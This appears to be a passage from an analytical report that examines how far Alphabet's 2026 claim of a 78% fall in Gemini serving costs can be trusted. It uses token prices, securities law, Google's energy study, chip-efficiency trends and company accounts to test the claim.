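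The price of a token is its serving cost plus the provider's margin, which can be negative. Suppose a provider spends $1 to serve a million tokens and charges $4. A year later it spends 50 cents and, because rivals have appeared, charges 60 cents. The price has fallen by a factor of about 6.7, but the cost only by a factor of 2. If a chip shortage had kept rivals away, the provider could have kept charging $4, and the price would not have reflected the halved cost.

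Some evidence suggests that competition sped up the fall in prices. Du found a break in the trend in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek began selling its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found a sudden price drop among models in the middle of the GPQA Diamond range. Month-by-month technical progress would not easily explain it, and open-weight models of the same quality showed no similar drop. On the maths problems, prices fell by a factor of 11.7 a year across all the best-value models and by a factor of 4.7 among the open-weight ones, which had thinner margins to cut. Epoch AI thought shrinking margins might explain some of the falls it measured, but found no clear evidence of this.

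DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% less than OpenAI charged for its own reasoning model, o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost, since no company could profitably sell reasoning so cheaply if it were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit on R1 and that the two models needed similar amounts of computing, neither of which is certain.

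*AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that companies with spare capacity were selling tokens for less than the extra cost of producing them, to win customers. It makes this argument briefly and gives no cost figures to support it. If the argument is right, part of the fall in market prices came from a subsidy, and prices could rise when the subsidy ends even if costs do not. Tunguz suspected that this had happened with OpenAI's flagship.

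Price and cost can also move in opposite directions. Google's list prices for new Gemini models rose over roughly the same period in which Alphabet reported a 78% fall in Gemini's serving cost. This is partly because the new models are better and may take more computing to run. But Alphabet has also been short of computing capacity throughout 2026, and a company that cannot meet demand gains little by passing savings on to customers.

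Open-weight prices are probably the best public guide to serving costs, because companies that host these models have little room for large margins. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for the best-value open-weight models fell by factors of 4.6 and 4.7 a year, very close to the 4.6 and 4.5 implied by Alphabet's two main claims. This makes Alphabet's rate plausible, but the closeness is partly luck, because the confidence intervals run from about 2 to about 10, and the factors dropped to 1.2 and 2.7 when the researchers included open-weight models that were poor value for money.

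## How much weight the claims can bear

Unlike people outside Google, Pichai can find out what an AI answer costs the company. He also made his claims in a setting where lying is legally risky. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, investors can sue a company over a false statement of an important fact. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, can also bring its own case.

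Predictions get more legal protection than statements about the past. At the start of the February 2026 call, Alphabet's head of investor relations warned that some remarks "may be considered forward-looking" and that results could differ. Such warnings help a company use the safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which limits private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. Alphabet's annual report, *Form 10-K*, also cites the Act. The safe harbour could cover Pichai's forecast of capital spending for 2026, but not his statement that Google had lowered Gemini's unit costs by 78%, because that described something that had already happened.

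The threat of a lawsuit makes a company unlikely to invent a figure, but does much less to stop it from choosing a flattering one. An investor who sues must show that the statement was false and important, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that the falsehood caused a loss. It is hard to show that a figure is false when nobody has defined the unit. If the cost per token fell by 78% and the cost per response by only 40%, Pichai's sentence would still be true. The US Supreme Court also held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that leaving out a fact does not in itself break Rule 10b-5, although a misleading half-truth can. Google probably had a calculation that showed a 78% fall, but it may have had others that showed smaller ones.

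### The SEC's checklist

The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis*, from January 2020, sets out how companies should present performance metrics in the section of annual and quarterly reports where managers explain the results. It does not mention earnings calls, so Alphabet did not violate it by giving only a percentage on a call, but the guidance still works well as a checklist.

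The SEC expects companies to define each metric and explain how they calculate it, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. If they change the method, they should consider explaining what changed, why, and how much difference it made. If the change is large, they should also consider recalculating earlier figures with the new method. In its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* for 2025, Alphabet already does much of this for cost-per-click, the average amount an advertiser pays per click on an ad.

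| The SEC's question | Cost-per-click, in the annual report | Gemini serving unit cost, on the February 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Revenue from clicks divided by the number of paid clicks | No definition, and no unit named |
| What does it cover? | Google's search pages and other properties, including Gmail, Maps and Play | "Gemini", with no list of products |
| How do managers use it? | To track how well traffic earns money | Not stated |
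| Has the method changed? | Alphabet says it updates its methods from time to time | Not stated, and the next call's figure covered something else |

The same part of the annual report discusses the cost of AI only in general terms. Alphabet expected the costs of running its infrastructure to rise significantly, because AI needs more computing than its older products, and it expected better models and chips to make its data centres more efficient. Neither this passage nor the discussion of the cost of revenues gives a serving cost. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) lists several things in the October 2026 quarterly report that Alphabet had left out of its earnings release, including advertising metrics, legal proceedings and changes to its risk factors, but a serving cost is not among them.

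When a company reports a metric every quarter, investors also see the bad results. Alphabet's quarterly report shows that the number of ads Google displayed on partner sites fell by 14% in a year, and the company could hardly have dropped the figure without investors noticing. Alphabet has not committed to reporting serving costs regularly, and it has changed what it measures from one call to the next. Suppose a company runs ten AI products whose costs fell by between 20% and 80%, with an average of 50%. If it announces only the best result, the 80% figure is true, but investors may assume it is typical. No auditor checks what executives say on a call, so nobody independent would have looked at the other nine products.

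### What Google's energy study adds

Google has published a method for measuring one related figure, the energy its Gemini app uses to answer a prompt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, 33 times less than a year earlier. It attributed a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 32, which leaves almost none of the reduction to be explained by new chips.

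The researchers, who all worked at Google, measured power use in the company's own data centres. Of the 0.24 watt-hours, the AI chips used 0.14 and the supporting processors and memory used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02, and cooling and other overheads used another 0.02. The study left out training, data storage, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres. When the researchers counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the figure for the same month fell to 0.10 watt-hours. Both figures are correct, although the first is 2.4 times the second. Alphabet's cost claims don't include enough detail to show which kind of figure they are.

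Outside researchers, including Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, criticised the study for leaving out the water that power stations use and for counting carbon emissions only after accounting for Google's clean energy purchases. Those objections do not affect the 33-fold fall in energy, but the way Google calculated the median might. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. The result can therefore jump when traffic moves between models.

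A small change in which models handle prompts can greatly reduce the median energy per prompt. Suppose a big model uses 8 watt-hours per prompt and handles 51% of prompts, while a small one uses 0.25 and handles the rest. The median is 8. If the big model's share falls to 49%, the median falls 32-fold to 0.25, but the average falls by less than 4%. Something like this may have happened in the Gemini app in July 2024, two months into the study's period, when Google moved the free version to Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of its smaller models. A 33-fold fall also implies that the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, more than double a well-known 2023 estimate of 3 for ChatGPT, so the starting point was probably unusually high.

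Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a lot of energy and distort the average. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user's prompt, but Google also pays for the expensive prompts, so its total bill depends on the average, which the study does not give.

Energy use can also fall faster than cost. A new chip may use less electricity for the same work and still be more expensive to buy. An idle machine draws less power than a busy one but loses value just as quickly, so idle time makes up a larger share of the cost than of the energy. Electricity is a small part of the total cost. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.24 watt-hours costs about 0.002 cents, or 1% of what Morgan Stanley estimated an ordinary search cost in 2022.

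These differences don't fully explain why energy fell 33-fold while the cost per unit fell only 4.5-fold in 2025. The study also tracked emissions that came largely from manufacturing the hardware, spread over the time the machines were in use. These fell 36-fold per prompt, mainly because each prompt needed less machine time. Hardware cost per median prompt must have fallen by a similar factor, unless an hour of machine time became much more expensive. The larger reasons for the gap are probably the use of a median, the different dates, and the restriction to text prompts in one app. The study cannot confirm the 78% figure, but it is good evidence that Google made large savings, and its list of causes resembles the one Pichai gave in February 2026.

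### How much chips can explain

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a buyer gets per dollar spent on AI chips grows by about 37% a year. At that rate, the 80% improvement that Pichai claimed for the TPU 8i would take nearly two years. Google announced the chip in April 2026, a year after its predecessor, Ironwood. The faster pace is believable, since Google designed the TPU 8i specifically for serving models, whereas Epoch AI's trend covers AI chips in general. But Pichai did not say what task Google used to measure performance, or whether "per dollar" referred to Google's costs or its customers' prices.

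The TPU 8i came too late to contribute to the 78% fall in 2025, but the trend roughly indicates how much that year's new chips could have. The fall is a factor of 4.5, and dividing it by the trend's 1.37 leaves about 3.3 for software, model design, utilisation and changes in the mix of traffic. This is close to the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues attributed to better algorithms. If utilisation improved by a factor of 1.4, as it did in the energy study, about 2.3 remains for models and software.

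A rate of 4.5 therefore doesn't require an unexplained breakthrough at Google, but quite different claims would also have passed this test. If Pichai had announced a fall of 65%, the remainder after hardware would have been 2.1, and for a fall of 85% it would have been 4.9. Neither figure would have looked suspicious, because the independent estimates have wide margins of error. The comparison could expose a wild exaggeration, such as a 99% cut in one year, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a fall of 65% from one of 78%.

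Pichai did not list hardware as a cause of the 78% fall in costs, so dividing by 1.37 to remove the effect of hardware may also be wrong. If new chips contributed little in 2025, nearly all of the 4.5-fold reduction must have come from models, software and utilisation.

### Checking against the accounts

Alphabet's spending keeps rising partly because use is growing, even if Google serves each token much more cheaply. The table shows the number of tokens that outside customers process directly through Google's models beside Alphabet's capital spending for the quarter. Alphabet gives the token counts on its calls, and the spending figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

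| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Q4 2025 | More than 10 billion | $27.9 billion |
| Q1 2026 | More than 16 billion | $35.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | About 22 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | $51.4 billion |

A company can cut its unit cost by three-quarters and still spend as much overall if usage grows enough. Token traffic grew by a factor of almost 4.6 in a year, so a 78% fall in the cost of each token over the same period would have left the total cost of serving that traffic about the same. This is only an illustration, because the 78% figure covers 2025 and may not refer to tokens, and the traffic figures leave out Google's own products, such as Search and the Gemini app.

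Much of the capital spending has little to do with answering today's requests. Alphabet also buys computers to train models and to rent to cloud customers, and it builds data centres that may not open for years. In October it kept its forecast for 2026 capital spending at $195 billion to $205 billion, according to NetEase's translation of the call. That was $20 billion more than its February forecast, and it expected spending to increase significantly further in 2027.

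Depreciation is closer to the cost of serving, but it lags behind spending because Alphabet counts it only once equipment is ready for use. It rose 49% to $8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while capital spending rose 114%. If 60% of that quarter's spending went on servers, as in late 2025, and Alphabet writes them off over six years, those servers alone will add about $1.3 billion to quarterly depreciation once they are in use. The cost per answer can keep falling only if Google uses them to handle enough extra work.

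Profit margins are ambiguous evidence of falling serving costs. Google Cloud's operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business, rose from 23.7% to 36.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Cheaper serving would help raise the margin, but so would high prices during a shortage of computing capacity. The margin also reflects Cloud's income from storage, security and the sale of complete systems built around Google's chips.

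Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives company-wide operating income of $40.6 billion on revenue of $127.6 billion. That is a margin of about 32%, up slightly from a year earlier. But a $3.5 billion European fine reduced profit in the 2025 quarter. Without the fine, that quarter's margin would have been about 34%, so the underlying trend was probably flat or slightly down.

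Alphabet's cash flow looks worse. The company spent $9.1 billion more in the quarter than its operations brought in, and covered the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Part of the shortfall came from paying a $5.2 billion European fine and from holding chips that Google had yet to deliver to customers. These figures don't contradict the claims about serving costs, but they can't confirm them either, because the accounts have no separate line for AI serving.

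### What a filing like Anthropic's can show

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a securities filing in 2026 that should be firmer evidence of cost than a remark on a call. When a company registers shares for sale to the public, an independent auditor must examine its annual accounts, and the company is liable to buyers for important errors in the filing, even honest ones. The most useful line is the cost of revenue, which for a company that sells access to AI models is mostly the computing it uses to serve customers.

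A company's cost of revenue does not show whether its cost per token is falling. Suppose its revenue rises from $100 million to $300 million in a year and its cost of revenue from $60 million to $120 million. It now spends 40 cents for each dollar of revenue, down from 60, but its cost per token could have fallen or risen, depending on what it charged. If it halved its prices, it must have sold six times as many tokens, and the cost of each fell by two-thirds. If it doubled its prices, it sold only 1.5 times as many, and the cost of each rose by a third.

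To calculate a unit cost, an outsider would also need to know the number of tokens and how the company accounts for free users, whose computing it might count as marketing. Anthropic's costs also differ from Google's because it rents much of its computing from cloud companies, including Google, so its bills include their profit. A filing of this kind can show whether an AI company earns more from its customers than it spends on serving them, which none of Alphabet's percentages can. But it may be less useful than a well-defined percentage for measuring how quickly the cost of a given answer is falling.

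### Using a claim in a forecast

A forecaster can reasonably take the 78% figure as evidence that Alphabet reduced the average cost of serving its AI severalfold in one year, even while it introduced better models. Because Alphabet did not define the unit and may have chosen a favourable one, it is safer to assume a reduction of about 2 to 6 times a year than the 4.5 times that 78% implies.

Projecting the rate forward is riskier because gains from utilisation run out. If costs kept falling by a factor of 4.5 a year, serving would be about 90 times cheaper after three years. If utilisation supplied a factor of 1.4 in 2025 and nothing afterwards, the annual factor would drop to 3.2 and the three-year total to about 33. The total would be lower still if part of the 2025 decline came from a one-off move of traffic to smaller models.

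The percentage is also a poor guide to other companies' costs. Google designs its own chips and can spread its engineering costs over billions of users, so a start-up that rents GPUs may see its costs fall more slowly. But a company that starts with badly tuned software could cut its costs faster than Google for a year or two.

Forecasts of total spending need an estimate of how many tokens people will use as well as of serving costs, and forecasts of profit also need an estimate of what people will pay. These estimates should take the expected fall in serving costs into account. When answers get cheaper, companies tend to offer longer ones and put AI into more products, so a forecaster who expects costs to fall quickly should usually expect use to grow faster too.

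Alphabet could make its next claim much more useful by reporting Gemini unit costs for 2026 with the same measure it used for 2025. Forecasters would learn more from even a 40% fall in that measure than from a 90% fall in a new one, because they could see whether costs were still falling as fast as in 2025.
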